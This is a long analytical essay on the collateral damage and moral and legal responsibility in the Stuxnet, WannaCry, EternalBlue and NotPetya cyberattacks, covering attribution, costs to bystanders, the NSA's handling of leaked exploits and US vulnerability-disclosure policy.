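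The operators' later conduct supports the same conclusion. Unlike Morris, they could send new code through their servers to any infected computer with an internet connection, at least until Symantec and others intervened, and Stuxnet already contained a routine for uninstalling itself. Kaminska and colleagues note that the operators probably could have removed the worm from computers outside the target and chose not to. A mass removal might have alerted victims or cut off a route into the plant, so the decision is weak evidence of indifference and better evidence that the operators put the mission ahead of cleaning up.

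### What the spread cost bystanders

The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but suffered no damage, according to Kaminska and colleagues. Most other victims outside Iran also seem to have escaped damage. Companies with infected office computers had to find and remove the worm, but their machinery kept running.

The safeguard was incomplete. The disabled routine for the S7-417, an industrial controller (PLC), had no equivalent of the check for particular converters and speeds. Falliere and colleagues describe how, when an engineer updated such a controller from an infected computer, the worm wrote dormant blocks of code to it and altered some of its configuration data. If the controller already had a data block with a certain number, the worm could also change three values in it, "potentially corrupting the PLC operation". They do not report a case where this happened,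 but this leftover part of the attack, which no longer worked, still posed a danger to unrelated factories that used the controller.

The most specific cost estimate comes from Rowe (2015), in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, who puts the collateral damage at a minimum of $2.9 million. He adds up five items:

- $277,000 for detecting and removing the worm, assuming 10 million infected machines and one second of a user's time on each, at $100 an hour
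- $1 million for analysing the worm and developing defences
- $100,000 for trying to identify who was responsible
- $1 million for crimes that reused its methods, assuming 10,000 incidents at $100 each
- $500,000 for what Iran wasted on retaliating against American targets

The total is less precise than it looks. Rowe's figure of 10 million machines is about a hundred times Symantec's count. Using the lower count would cut the first item to less than $3,000 but leave the total at about $2.6 million, because most of the total comes from the round figures for analysis and crime. The assumption of one second per machine affects the total far more. Elsewhere Rowe puts the cost of restoring a computer after a cyberattack at several thousand dollars. If the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran had each needed one hour of work at his rate, the removal alone would have cost $4 million.

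The last item also doesn't belong in an estimate of harm to bystanders, since Iran was the target. Without it, the total is about $2.4 million. Rowe separately mentions an Iranian allegation that an exploding centrifuge killed a worker, but does not rely on it. The estimate is most useful for showing that the harm to each victim was small and that much of the cost fell on people whose computers were never infected, such as the analysts in Russia, Germany and the United States who spent months analyzing the worm without being paid by those responsible for it.

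### What no government has admitted

*A Fierce Domain Stuxnet* describes the worm as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign against Iran called Olympic Games, and press reports have long named Israel as a partner. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation. Claims about the alleged insider at Natanz, the reasons for the more aggressive version and any forecast of its spread rest on reporting or inference.

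The code does not establish who wrote Stuxnet. One file path in it contains the word "myrtus", which some people connected with the biblical Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle. The worm also did not infect any computer that had the number 19790509 in a certain setting. The number can be read as 9 May 1979, the date when Iran's new government executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Iranian Jew. Falliere and colleagues reported both clues but warned against drawing conclusions from either, since attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else.

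Schouwenberg argued that as long as nobody claimed responsibility, Stuxnet's developers "really had nothing to lose by letting the worm spread". He overstated this, because the wide spread exposed the worm, and within months Symantec and Langner had published how it worked. But with nobody claiming responsibility, the owners of the other infected computers had no one to seek compensation from.

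## WannaCry: a known author and an unclear purpose

Unlike Stuxnet, WannaCry led to criminal charges against a named North Korean programmer. American prosecutors filed them about a year after the worm locked files around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. They had strong evidence that a North Korean hacking group had built the worm, but much weaker evidence of what the group wanted from it. Security researchers have proposed three quite different motives.

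### Friday, 12 May 2017

WannaCry combined ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, with a component that let it spread by itself. That component used EternalBlue, an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, to exploit a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Microsoft reported that the attack code worked only on unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems. It had released a patch on 14 March, but two months later many organisations still hadn't installed it.

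WannaCry could spread without anyone opening an attachment. *Criminal Complaint* (2018), the FBI agent Nathan Shields's sworn case against the programmer, describes how an infected machine tried every address on its local network and then connected to random addresses on the internet. When one of these answered, the worm tried the neighbouring addresses, which might belong to the same organisation. A timer gradually moved the search to new ranges.

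WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Shields, citing Europol and others, reports hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

The number could have been much higher. When the worm started on a new machine, it tried to contact a long, random-looking domain that nobody had registered, and it continued only if the connection failed. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, noticed the domain that afternoon and registered it.

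MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains that registering the domain was routine. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year so that infected machines would connect to his servers, where he could count them and warn their owners. He did not know that this one would stop the worm, and a colleague who read the code told him, wrongly, that the registration had triggered the encryption. He ran the worm on a test machine and nothing happened. Then he blocked the domain and ran it again. He was delighted when it encrypted his files, because this showed that the registration had stopped the worm.

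Registering the domain did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted, and it stopped only copies that checked that domain. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a variant that used a different domain, which the company registered. About one infected machine a second was trying to reach the new domain.

### The damage to the English health service

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. The worm locked staff out of their devices at 34 of them. (Shields gives 37, an early count that included three trusts by mistake.) The other 46 reported no infection, but many shut down their email and other systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 603 other health organisations, nearly all family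 doctors' practices.

Staff went back to pen and paper, and five trusts sent emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but nobody recorded how many ambulances and patients had to go elsewhere.

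The NHS had not worked out what the attack cost when the auditors reported. Adaptive Security, a cybersecurity company, cites a later estimate of £92 million, 78% of it for restoring computer systems afterwards. It also warns that the often-repeated figure of $4 billion for worldwide losses comes from an unpublished model.

There is no evidence that the attackers selected hospitals, and the National Audit Office states that the NHS was not the specific target. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions. NHS England's explanation is that the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain. Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported copies of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, and the NHS's computing agency had sent alerts about the patch in March and April.

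Shields also found no sign that the worm targeted particular victims as it spread after the first infection. The operators may have chosen the first victim, which investigators have not publicly identified.

### The trail to North Korea

Shields argues first that the same people wrote three versions of WannaCry, and then that these people had carried out earlier attacks for North Korea.

The first two versions appeared in February and March 2017. They hit few victims because they could spread only within a network whose passwords the attackers had already stolen. The May version was nearly identical to them apart from its new way of spreading. FBI staff found no sign that anyone had published the earlier versions' source code, and anyone else would have struggled to make the changes without it. The ransom notes of the March and May versions both listed their author as "Messi". The March note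 recorded 156 minutes of editing and the May note four, so the author had probably reused the text.

Shared code is part of the evidence linking WannaCry to earlier attacks. Its February version contained a table of data for imitating the start of an encrypted web connection. The same table was in malware from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and from break-ins at several banks. Symantec had already connected WannaCry to Lazarus, security companies' name for the group behind the Sony attack.

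Shared code is not conclusive, since another group could copy it from an infected machine, perhaps to shift the blame. The servers and accounts are stronger evidence. The malware that delivered the second version received commands from a computer in Saudi Arabia. The group had broken into that computer by April 2015 and used it to create an email account that sent malicious messages to banks in Bangladesh. In 2016, someone at a North Korean internet address connected to another of the malware's control servers. On five days between 23 April and 12 May 2017, someone at a North Korean address also visited the blog of a researcher who was reconstructing EternalBlue.

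The complaint names Park Jin Hyok, who worked for Chosun Expo, which Shields describes as a front company for the North Korean government. Shields ties Park to the group through overlapping email accounts and attributes the worm to the group as a whole. A complaint requires only probable cause, and no defence lawyer has tested the evidence because Park has not stood trial.

In May 2017, North Korea "angrily dismissed" reports linking it to WannaCry, according to a SecurityWeek story reproduced in ePanorama's *An NSA-derived ransomware worm is shutting down computers worldwide* (2017). The denial came a year before the complaint, so it did not address the records of servers and accounts.

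Attributing WannaCry to Lazarus does not establish the attack's purpose, because the group has committed both sabotage and theft. It disabled thousands of computers at Sony, which was about to release a comedy about North Korea's leader, and it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Symantec thought WannaCry looked more like ordinary cybercrime than a state campaign, and said the technical details did not allow it to attribute the motive to any particular state.

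### A ransom that victims could hardly pay

WannaCry demanded $300 in Bitcoin. Its ransom note warned that the price would double after three days and that the files would be gone after seven, according to Symantec's *What you need to know about the WannaCry Ransomware*. Extortionists who want people to keep paying have to return the files, so most ransomware gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address to show who has paid. WannaCry sent its victims to the same three addresses. Two days after the outbreak, Check Point Research knew of no one who had recovered any files, and it advised victims not to pay.

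McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* reports that the worm's authors handled the encryption keys carefully and gave each infected computer its own identification number, but apparently left out any means of connecting a payment to that number. McAfee found the omission hard to attribute to incompetence, and its limited testing suggested that paying did not produce a key. The company considered making money, testing the ransomware and causing disruption as possible motives. Computer Weekly's *WannaCry an example of pseudo-ransomware, says McAfee* reports that the company's chief scientist, Raj Samani, later called the attack "pseudo-ransomware".

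Symantec had a simpler explanation. The program contained code to create a Bitcoin address for each computer, but the code failed because of a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The program then used three built-in addresses instead.

McAfee's recording of the worm's network traffic fits this account. When a victim pressed the "Check Payment" button, the program sent its operators the identification number and the Bitcoin address the victim had been told to pay. If every victim had a different address, that message would have been enough to match the payment to the payer. The worm's developers had therefore probably built a way to identify who had paid, but it broke.

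The operators soon released a version without the bug, which Symantec took as a sign that their "main goal was to make money", according to SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake*. They also sent messages to infected computers, asking victims for their own Bitcoin addresses. Shields mentions anecdotal reports that some victims recovered their files after sending the operators proof of payment. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* cites reports that a few recovered theirs just by claiming they had paid. All this was a lot of effort for a disguise, especially since McAfee showed that the decryption tool worked with the right key, though saboteurs might still have done it to look like extortionists.

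By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000, or roughly one payment for every 600 infected computers. Samani saw the gap between this sum and the $325 million collected by another ransomware program, CryptoWall, as evidence that money was not the aim. But the takings are a poor guide to how much the operators had hoped to collect, because Hutchins stopped most of the outbreak on its first day, and security companies and the NHS advised victims not to pay. The operators did want the money they received, since they later moved the ransoms from both the second and third versions through exchanges and converted them into Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

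### Did they release it too early?

The three shared addresses also led the security company Recorded Future to suggest a "targeted attack gone horribly wrong", according to IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*. In this view, the attackers had prepared for a few victims and did not expect thousands. The earlier versions did hit only a few organisations. But the May version contained a routine written to attack random internet addresses and keep moving to new ones, which nobody would build for an attack on a few chosen victims.

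More plausibly, the operators released WannaCry before they had finished it. On 9 May, the security company RiskSense published working code for the exploit. Shields reports that another company, BAE Systems, found that the worm's authors had probably copied at least part of that code. If so, they had about three days to combine it with their ransomware and test the result, and they could easily have left a bug in the payment system.

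The evidence does not show whether the attackers launched the worm in a hurry or let a test copy escape. In one of the earlier attacks, they had stored the ransomware under a file name that Windows would not run and renamed it only when they were ready. Symantec thought this was probably a precaution against an accident.

An early release would explain why the payment system failed, but not why the authors built one. It is therefore compatible with both a plan to make money and McAfee's idea that the operators were testing their ransomware.

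The stopping domain is harder to interpret. One theory is that the authors wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread too far. MalwareTech thinks it was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware on isolated machines that answer every internet request, so a reply from a domain that doesn't exist suggests that the program is running on one of those machines. An older criminal program, Necurs, checked five random domains for this reason. WannaCry's authors used a single fixed domain, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it stopped as if it were on a researcher's machine.

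Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, rejects both explanations. Researchers routinely register domains like this one, so WannaCry's creators should have expected someone to do it quickly. They could also have built in a way to stop the worm that was much harder for outsiders to find.

If the operators included the domain so that they could stop the worm, they had foreseen an uncontrolled spread and probably did not want as much disruption as possible. But connections to the domain began at about 8 a.m. UTC, and the operators still had not registered it when Hutchins got home from lunch five and a half hours later, although they might have worried about leaving a trail. It seems more likely that the domain was a failed check for analysis, partly because that fits the other signs of haste. This explanation would not help to show whether the motive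 was profit or disruption, since extortionists and saboteurs both want to avoid analysis.

SecurityWeek also reported a variant with no domain check that still used the original payment addresses. Some people inferred that the same criminals had removed the check to keep the worm spreading, which would be good evidence against the brake theory. But anyone could have edited the program without changing the addresses.

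The operators most likely wanted money, and they probably released the worm before it was ready. The main evidence that they wanted disruption is the broken payment system and the small amount of money collected, and both have ordinary explanations. But no message or order from the operators stating WannaCry's purpose has become public, and McAfee doubted that the available information could settle the question.

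### What the charges left open

When prosecutors made the complaint public in September 2018, US officials condemned different things. *North Korean Hacking Team Responsible for Global WannaCry* (2018) quotes Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin accusing North Korea of trying to "generate illicit revenues". An official quoted by the US Department of Justice described malware that had "crippled thousands of victims' computer systems".

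Prosecutors did not have to choose between these descriptions to charge Park. He faced one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and related offences. The wire fraud count fits an attack for profit, but it also covered the bank thefts, so it did not depend on the purpose of WannaCry. Nor did the computer fraud count, which included extortion and all three of the damage offences that Congress created after the Morris case. A later indictment, which added two defendants, alleged that the wider campaign was "for revenge or financial gain", according to the US Department of Justice.

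If the operators launched WannaCry deliberately, they meant to break into strangers' computers and encrypt the files, whether they wanted money or chaos. Governments could condemn that without knowing the motive. Nothing suggests that the operators also wanted to harm hospitals, but they sent the worm to random addresses across the internet with no rule to keep it out of hospitals, and it is hard to believe that they never considered what it might reach. Recklessness about the harm to hospitals is therefore easier to support than purpose or negligence. If a test copy escaped instead, the case for recklessness would depend on how they had handled it, and the published evidence does not cover that.

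## EternalBlue: the responsibility of those who built the leaked exploit

WannaCry's makers spread their worm with EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) that someone else had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA launched neither WannaCry nor NotPetya, and nothing suggests that it wanted either attack. But it built the exploit that both worms used, and its share of the blame depends on how it protected that exploit and what it did after losing it.

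### How the exploit got out

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering hacking tools it claimed to have taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who its members were. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other tools for attacking Windows. WannaCry used it on 12 May, and NotPetya used it on 27 June.

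The NSA has not officially acknowledged building EternalBlue. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slams NSA for WannaCry ransomware* reported that outside researchers had matched WannaCry to the leaked code. Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, stated as fact in the company's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the NSA owned the exploit. Unnamed former officials told The Washington Post that month that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. A warning would explain why the patch came out a month before the leak, but the agency has not publicly confirmed giving one.

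### The case against the NSA

Smith blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. If the NSA had reported the flaw behind EternalBlue when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it before anyone stole the exploit, possibly years before. The agency chose to keep the flaw secret, then failed to keep the exploit secure. It could also foresee how others would use the exploit, since criminals and rival states want to get into the same computers.

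Smith compared the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. The White House later accepted a similar standard when Rob Joyce, its cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* that the government must guard software flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard traditional weapons. Losing EternalBlue was a serious failure by that standard, whoever took it.

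In some ways the missile comparison understates the NSA's responsibility. An exploit can be copied without removing the original, and any number of people can then use the copy, whereas a stolen missile is missing from the store and can be fired only once. In other ways the comparison overstates the NSA's responsibility. A Tomahawk comes with a warhead, but EternalBlue only provided a way in, and WannaCry's creators supplied the payload that locked people's files. The comparison also leaves out Microsoft's part, since the exploit worked only because of a defect in Microsoft's product.

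The NSA's conduct is hardest to defend in the seven months between August 2016 and March 2017. Before then, a leak was a general risk of keeping such tools, but once the Shadow Brokers appeared, the agency had reason to think that an outsider held some of its collection. Public evidence does not show whether the NSA knew EternalBlue was missing and delayed telling Microsoft, which would look reckless, or could not work out what it had lost, which would be closer to negligence.

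### How much the replies remove

One reply is that other people made their own choices. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit, the security company RiskSense published its own working code for it, and North Korean hackers put it in a worm.

These choices rule out the claim that the NSA attacked anyone with WannaCry, but they are a weak defense against a charge of carelessness. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine cabinet open can't excuse it by pointing out that the thief decided to steal, because the lock is there to stop thieves. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as ending an earlier party's liability, but many make an exception when the earlier party had a duty to guard against that crime.

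The patch is a better defence, especially if the NSA prompted it. Without it, the April leak would have exposed every Windows computer that had the flaw. But WannaCry's victims had only 59 days to install the patch, and Smith conceded that updating complex systems can be "a formidable practical challenge". Microsoft took additional steps to help users of older, unsupported versions of Windows only after the worm had struck. The defence is stronger for NotPetya, which came 105 days after the patch.

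Organisations that ignored the patch, including many in the English health service, share responsibility. But blame is not a fixed amount, so a hospital's failure does not reduce the NSA's responsibility. The patients who lost appointments had no say over software updates. The NSA also knows how slowly people patch their computers, because breaking into computers is part of its work.

The last reply, that the worms had other ways to spread, is stronger for NotPetya than for WannaCry. WannaCry's earlier versions, which relied on stolen passwords, had hit few victims, so the May outbreak depended almost entirely on EternalBlue. NotPetya entered its first victims through a software update and could also spread with stolen passwords, so much of its damage might have happened without the leak.

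Joyce also argued, in defense of keeping some flaws secret, that the flaws the US government disclosed were unlikely to be the ones its adversaries were exploiting. If he was right, the people who wrote WannaCry would probably not have found this flaw by themselves, and the leak mattered more. The NSA is responsible for guarding the exploit carelessly, and its responsibility is considerably greater for WannaCry than for NotPetya.

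### Damage from use and damage from reuse

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, three American specialists in computer security and policy, distinguish two kinds of unwanted damage from a cyber weapon. Direct damage results immediately from the attack, as when a worm disables a bystander's computers. Reuse damage comes later, when another party uses the weapon, or one that works on the same principles, for its own purposes.

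A weapon that does little direct harm to bystanders can still be dangerous if others learn from it or reuse it. Stuxnet's target check kept direct damage to bystanders small, but the worm also showed everyone that a USB drive could carry an attack into an isolated plant. EternalBlue is a more extreme case, because all the damage described here came from reuse, and there is no public evidence that the NSA's own use of it harmed bystanders.

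Bellovin and his co-authors think cyber weapons spread more easily than conventional ones, partly because code, unlike a missile, usually does not destroy itself when used. Learning that a technique works can be enough to inspire the victim to imitate it. The victim may also copy particular methods or reconstruct the program. An intelligence agency could presumably do this at least as well as the private researchers who took Stuxnet apart.

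The attacker has two main ways to limit this. It can make the recovered code hard to use, for example by having the part that breaks in delete itself after fetching the payload, or by encrypting the important parts with a key derived from the target computer's settings. It can also disclose the flaw once the weapon has served its purpose, so that potential victims can patch it, but disclosure also helps other attackers strike people who patch slowly.

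Encryption tied to a target protects a weapon if an adversary finds it on a victim's machine. It would have done little to protect EternalBlue, because the thieves obtained a working tool. Disclosing the vulnerability would have helped, but it is difficult to say when a general-purpose exploit has served its purpose. Stuxnet had one intended target, whereas an intelligence agency that can enter most Windows computers will always have more targets to pursue.

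### The law on assisting another state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rule on assistance in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the state must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and that the aid must actually do so.

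EternalBlue helped WannaCry, and encrypting hospital computers around the world would probably have been wrongful for the United States as well. But the NSA did not give North Korea the exploit, and nothing indicates that it knew about the worm beforehand. The rule requires knowledge of the particular wrong, so a general awareness that stolen tools are dangerous is not enough. The rule also applies only when the wrongdoer is another state, so it would not cover a criminal gang that downloaded the same file.

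A duty to handle dangerous tools carefully would fit a case of theft better. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended voluntary norms under which states would try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report flaws. Microsoft called for stricter rules in February 2017, proposing a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. States have not adopted such a treaty.

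### How the United States decides what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide, case by case, whether to disclose zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that some of these flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them.

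The White House kept the process largely classified until it published a charter on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Inside Privacy attributes the publication partly to criticism over attacks that had reportedly exploited flaws the government withheld.

An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A board of officials from several agencies then weighs whether to disclose it. According to the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the government should disclose the flaw unless it has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review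 Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) reports that if the board votes for disclosure, the government tells the vendor within seven business days when possible.

Joyce rejected the demand that the government disclose every flaw, calling such disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He knew of no country that did so. He also promised that the board would regularly reconsider any flaw it kept secret. If the NSA really held EternalBlue for more than five years, such reviews would have given it several chances to report the flaw, though the charter does not guarantee that it would have done so.

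Critics saw the charter's legal status as its main weakness. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes one of them, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America, who warned that any administration could change the charter "with the stroke of a pen". The administration abolished Joyce's post in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities*. Congress has since required annual reporting by law, but that does not oblige the government to disclose any particular flaw.

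The government has published few figures on the flaws it finds. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. The government did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. Joyce had predicted that annual reports would disprove talk of "massive stockpiles", but the government did not reveal how many flaws it had kept, as Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws it found that year or only a small part of them.

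Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the process must change because AI is about to uncover far more flaws. A board that discloses a few dozen a year would struggle to weigh thousands individually. Better tools for finding flaws also make it more likely that two countries will find the same one, which weakens Joyce's case for keeping any. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government, infrastructure companies and open-source developers receive reports of flaws and patch them quickly. Faster patching shortens the useful life of a stolen exploit, but somebody still has to decide which flaws the intelligence agencies may keep secret.

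### Who answered for later leaks

Nobody has faced public charges for giving EternalBlue to the Shadow Brokers. Prosecutors succeeded in a separate case against Peter Williams, the Australian former general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. Trenchant had meant them only for the US government and selected allies.

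The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, received $1.3 million, and kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the theft. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to pay $1.3 million in restitution. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker.

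The charges were two counts of stealing trade secrets, so prosecutors had to prove what Williams took from his employer but not how anyone later used it. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that, according to his lawyer, Williams sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm". Even if that is true, he had considered the possibility of harm and gone ahead. The FBI described his employer as a victim of the theft. The case therefore did not test whether a company that builds exploits owes anything to people who are attacked with them.

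A second leak has more known victims and nobody publicly held responsible. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. Help Net Security's *Coruna* lists three successive users that Google observed in 2025:

- a customer of a surveillance company, in February
- a suspected Russian espionage group, which planted it on Ukrainian websites in July
- the operators of fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites, in December

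Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The Hacker News (2026) reports that nobody knows how the kit changed hands. The dates would fit a sale by Williams, but *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) describes TechCrunch's account of how the United States lost control of the kit as speculation. Most of the flaws were years old, and Apple had fixed most, probably all, of them, but the kit still worked against phones whose owners had not updated them. Here too, the availability of a patch only partly excuses an originator.

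### Captured and copied weapons

Reuse damage is also possible with autonomous weapons. A military might test a drone thoroughly and restrict it to one model of enemy tank, and the drone might never strike anything else while that military operates it. But an enemy who captures the drone and can alter its software may change the target description from the tank to a bus. The restrictions that limit direct damage do not protect against a new owner who can edit them.

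The drone's software can be copied into thousands of other weapons, but whoever copies it still has to obtain aircraft and explosives. WannaCry's creators used their victims' own computers to spread it. The later user of the drone software therefore contributes more to the harm than they did, and the originator's share of responsibility should usually be smaller than the NSA's share in WannaCry.

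On the other hand, the replies about patching mostly don't apply to targeting software. Nobody can install an update that makes a person invisible to it. A military that loses such software can warn other governments about how the software recognises targets, and the seven months before Microsoft's patch suggest that it should do so quickly. But its enemies would benefit from the same warning, so it would have a strong motive to say nothing.

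More of the protection therefore has to be in place before the loss. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in their hardware and software. A drone could erase its decryption keys when someone opens the casing. That might stop a soldier who picks one up from a field, but not an insider like Williams, who could copy the software from the manufacturer's network before anyone had locked it to a particular machine.

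Copying also makes it harder to establish who launched a strike. WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, but governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Investigators who recognise the targeting software in a drone's wreckage may learn who wrote it, but they would need other evidence, such as radio links, purchase records or the launch site, to show who sent the drone.

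## NotPetya: an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, computers across the country began to show a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Ukrainian banks, government agencies, supermarkets and railways lost the use of their machines. A Danish shipping line, a French construction company and Russia's largest oil producer did too. The program contained code from Petya, a ransomware family that criminals had used since 2016, but it differed enough for researchers to call it NotPetya.

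Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya had a clear main target, Ukraine, which had at least three quarters of the reported infections. Several governments later blamed Russia, which was already in an undeclared armed conflict with Ukraine. It is much less clear what the attackers expected to happen in the other 60 or so countries.

### A tax program as the way in

Only two companies supplied the tax software that Ukraine required, as Satter, Olsen and Bajak reported in *Global cyberattack seems intent on havoc, not extortion* (2017). NotPetya first spread through one of the two products, M.E.Doc. The attackers broke into its maker's systems and put a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling a computer, in the program's regular updates. The Slovak antivirus company ESET identified three such updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, in *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017). ESET thought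 the attackers could hardly have added the backdoor without the program's source code.

Each tampered copy of M.E.Doc checked the maker's official server for updates, as a normal copy would, but it added information about the victim to the request and could receive commands in the reply. An administrator watching the network would have seen only an accounting program connecting to its maker. One of the available commands matched the way NotPetya first started on victims' machines.

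From there NotPetya spread by itself. It collected passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to others, which worked especially well if an administrator had recently used the infected one. It also used EternalBlue, the leaked NSA exploit, on computers that lacked Microsoft's patch. Roel Schouwenberg argued in Vice that NotPetya spread mainly through stolen passwords and would have spread about as well without the exploit.

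NotPetya's ransom demand was almost certainly a disguise. WannaCry's payment system probably failed because of a bug, but NotPetya's authors had changed the code they took from Petya so that victims could not recover their disks. ESET wrote that they "did all that they could to make data decryption very unlikely". Satter and colleagues report that NotPetya's payment scheme relied on one email address, which stopped working almost immediately, and one bitcoin account, which took in about $10,000.

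### How one Ukrainian office shut down Maersk

The Danish company A.P. Moller-Maersk, one of the world's largest container shippers, was among the early victims. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources by an American government laboratory, traces the infection to a single server:

1. On 22 June Maersk's Ukrainian office installed the tampered M.E.Doc update on the server.
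2. On 26 June an administrator logged in to it, which left credentials there for NotPetya to collect.
3. On 27 June, at about noon in Ukraine, the attack began, and NotPetya spread through Maersk's networks in seven minutes.
4. Within about an hour it had disabled the company's computer systems worldwide.

Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Seventeen of its port terminals had trouble with cranes or entrance gates, and staff worked by hand. At a port near Mumbai, containers piled up because ships could not load them. The company restored its global applications after 13 days, but some systems took weeks. A former Maersk executive later put the cost at $350 million, of which $30 million was for recovery, so most of it was presumably lost business.

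NotPetya could reach Maersk's computers in other countries through the company's private network, without searching the internet for them. ESET found that it used EternalBlue only against internal addresses, the kind that computers have within a private network, whereas WannaCry had attacked random internet addresses. Multinational companies connect their offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that join distant computers into one private network. A server in Ukraine could therefore reach a computer in Denmark as easily as one in the same building.

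Some firms also had VPN links to business partners. NotPetya could cross these links and infect companies that had never installed M.E.Doc, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. The attackers had chosen an entry point mostly confined to Ukraine, but the private networks behind it extended beyond the country.

### Who was hit, and what it cost

Idaho National Laboratory says 75% of the reported infections were in Ukraine, while Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* gives a figure of 80% of affected systems. The total number of infections is uncertain. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer cites an estimate of 500,000 disabled computers in Ukraine alone, but it comes from one anonymous security expert, who extrapolated from what he saw while helping several large companies.

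Most of the financial harm was probably outside Ukraine. Maschmeyer reports that the attack reduced Ukraine's gross domestic product by about 0.5% in 2017. The country's economy then produced a little over $110 billion a year, so the loss was roughly $550 million, not much more than Maersk alone lost. The usual estimate of worldwide damage is more than $10 billion. A company's losses are not the same as a fall in national output, but the gap between the two figures is probably too large for that difference to explain.

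Public evidence for the $10 billion figure is thin. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to WIRED for *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). In its public statement, the White House said only "billions of dollars". The total is equivalent to nearly 30 losses the size of Maersk's, which is plausible because NotPetya disrupted dozens of large organisations. Without a published breakdown, however, the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

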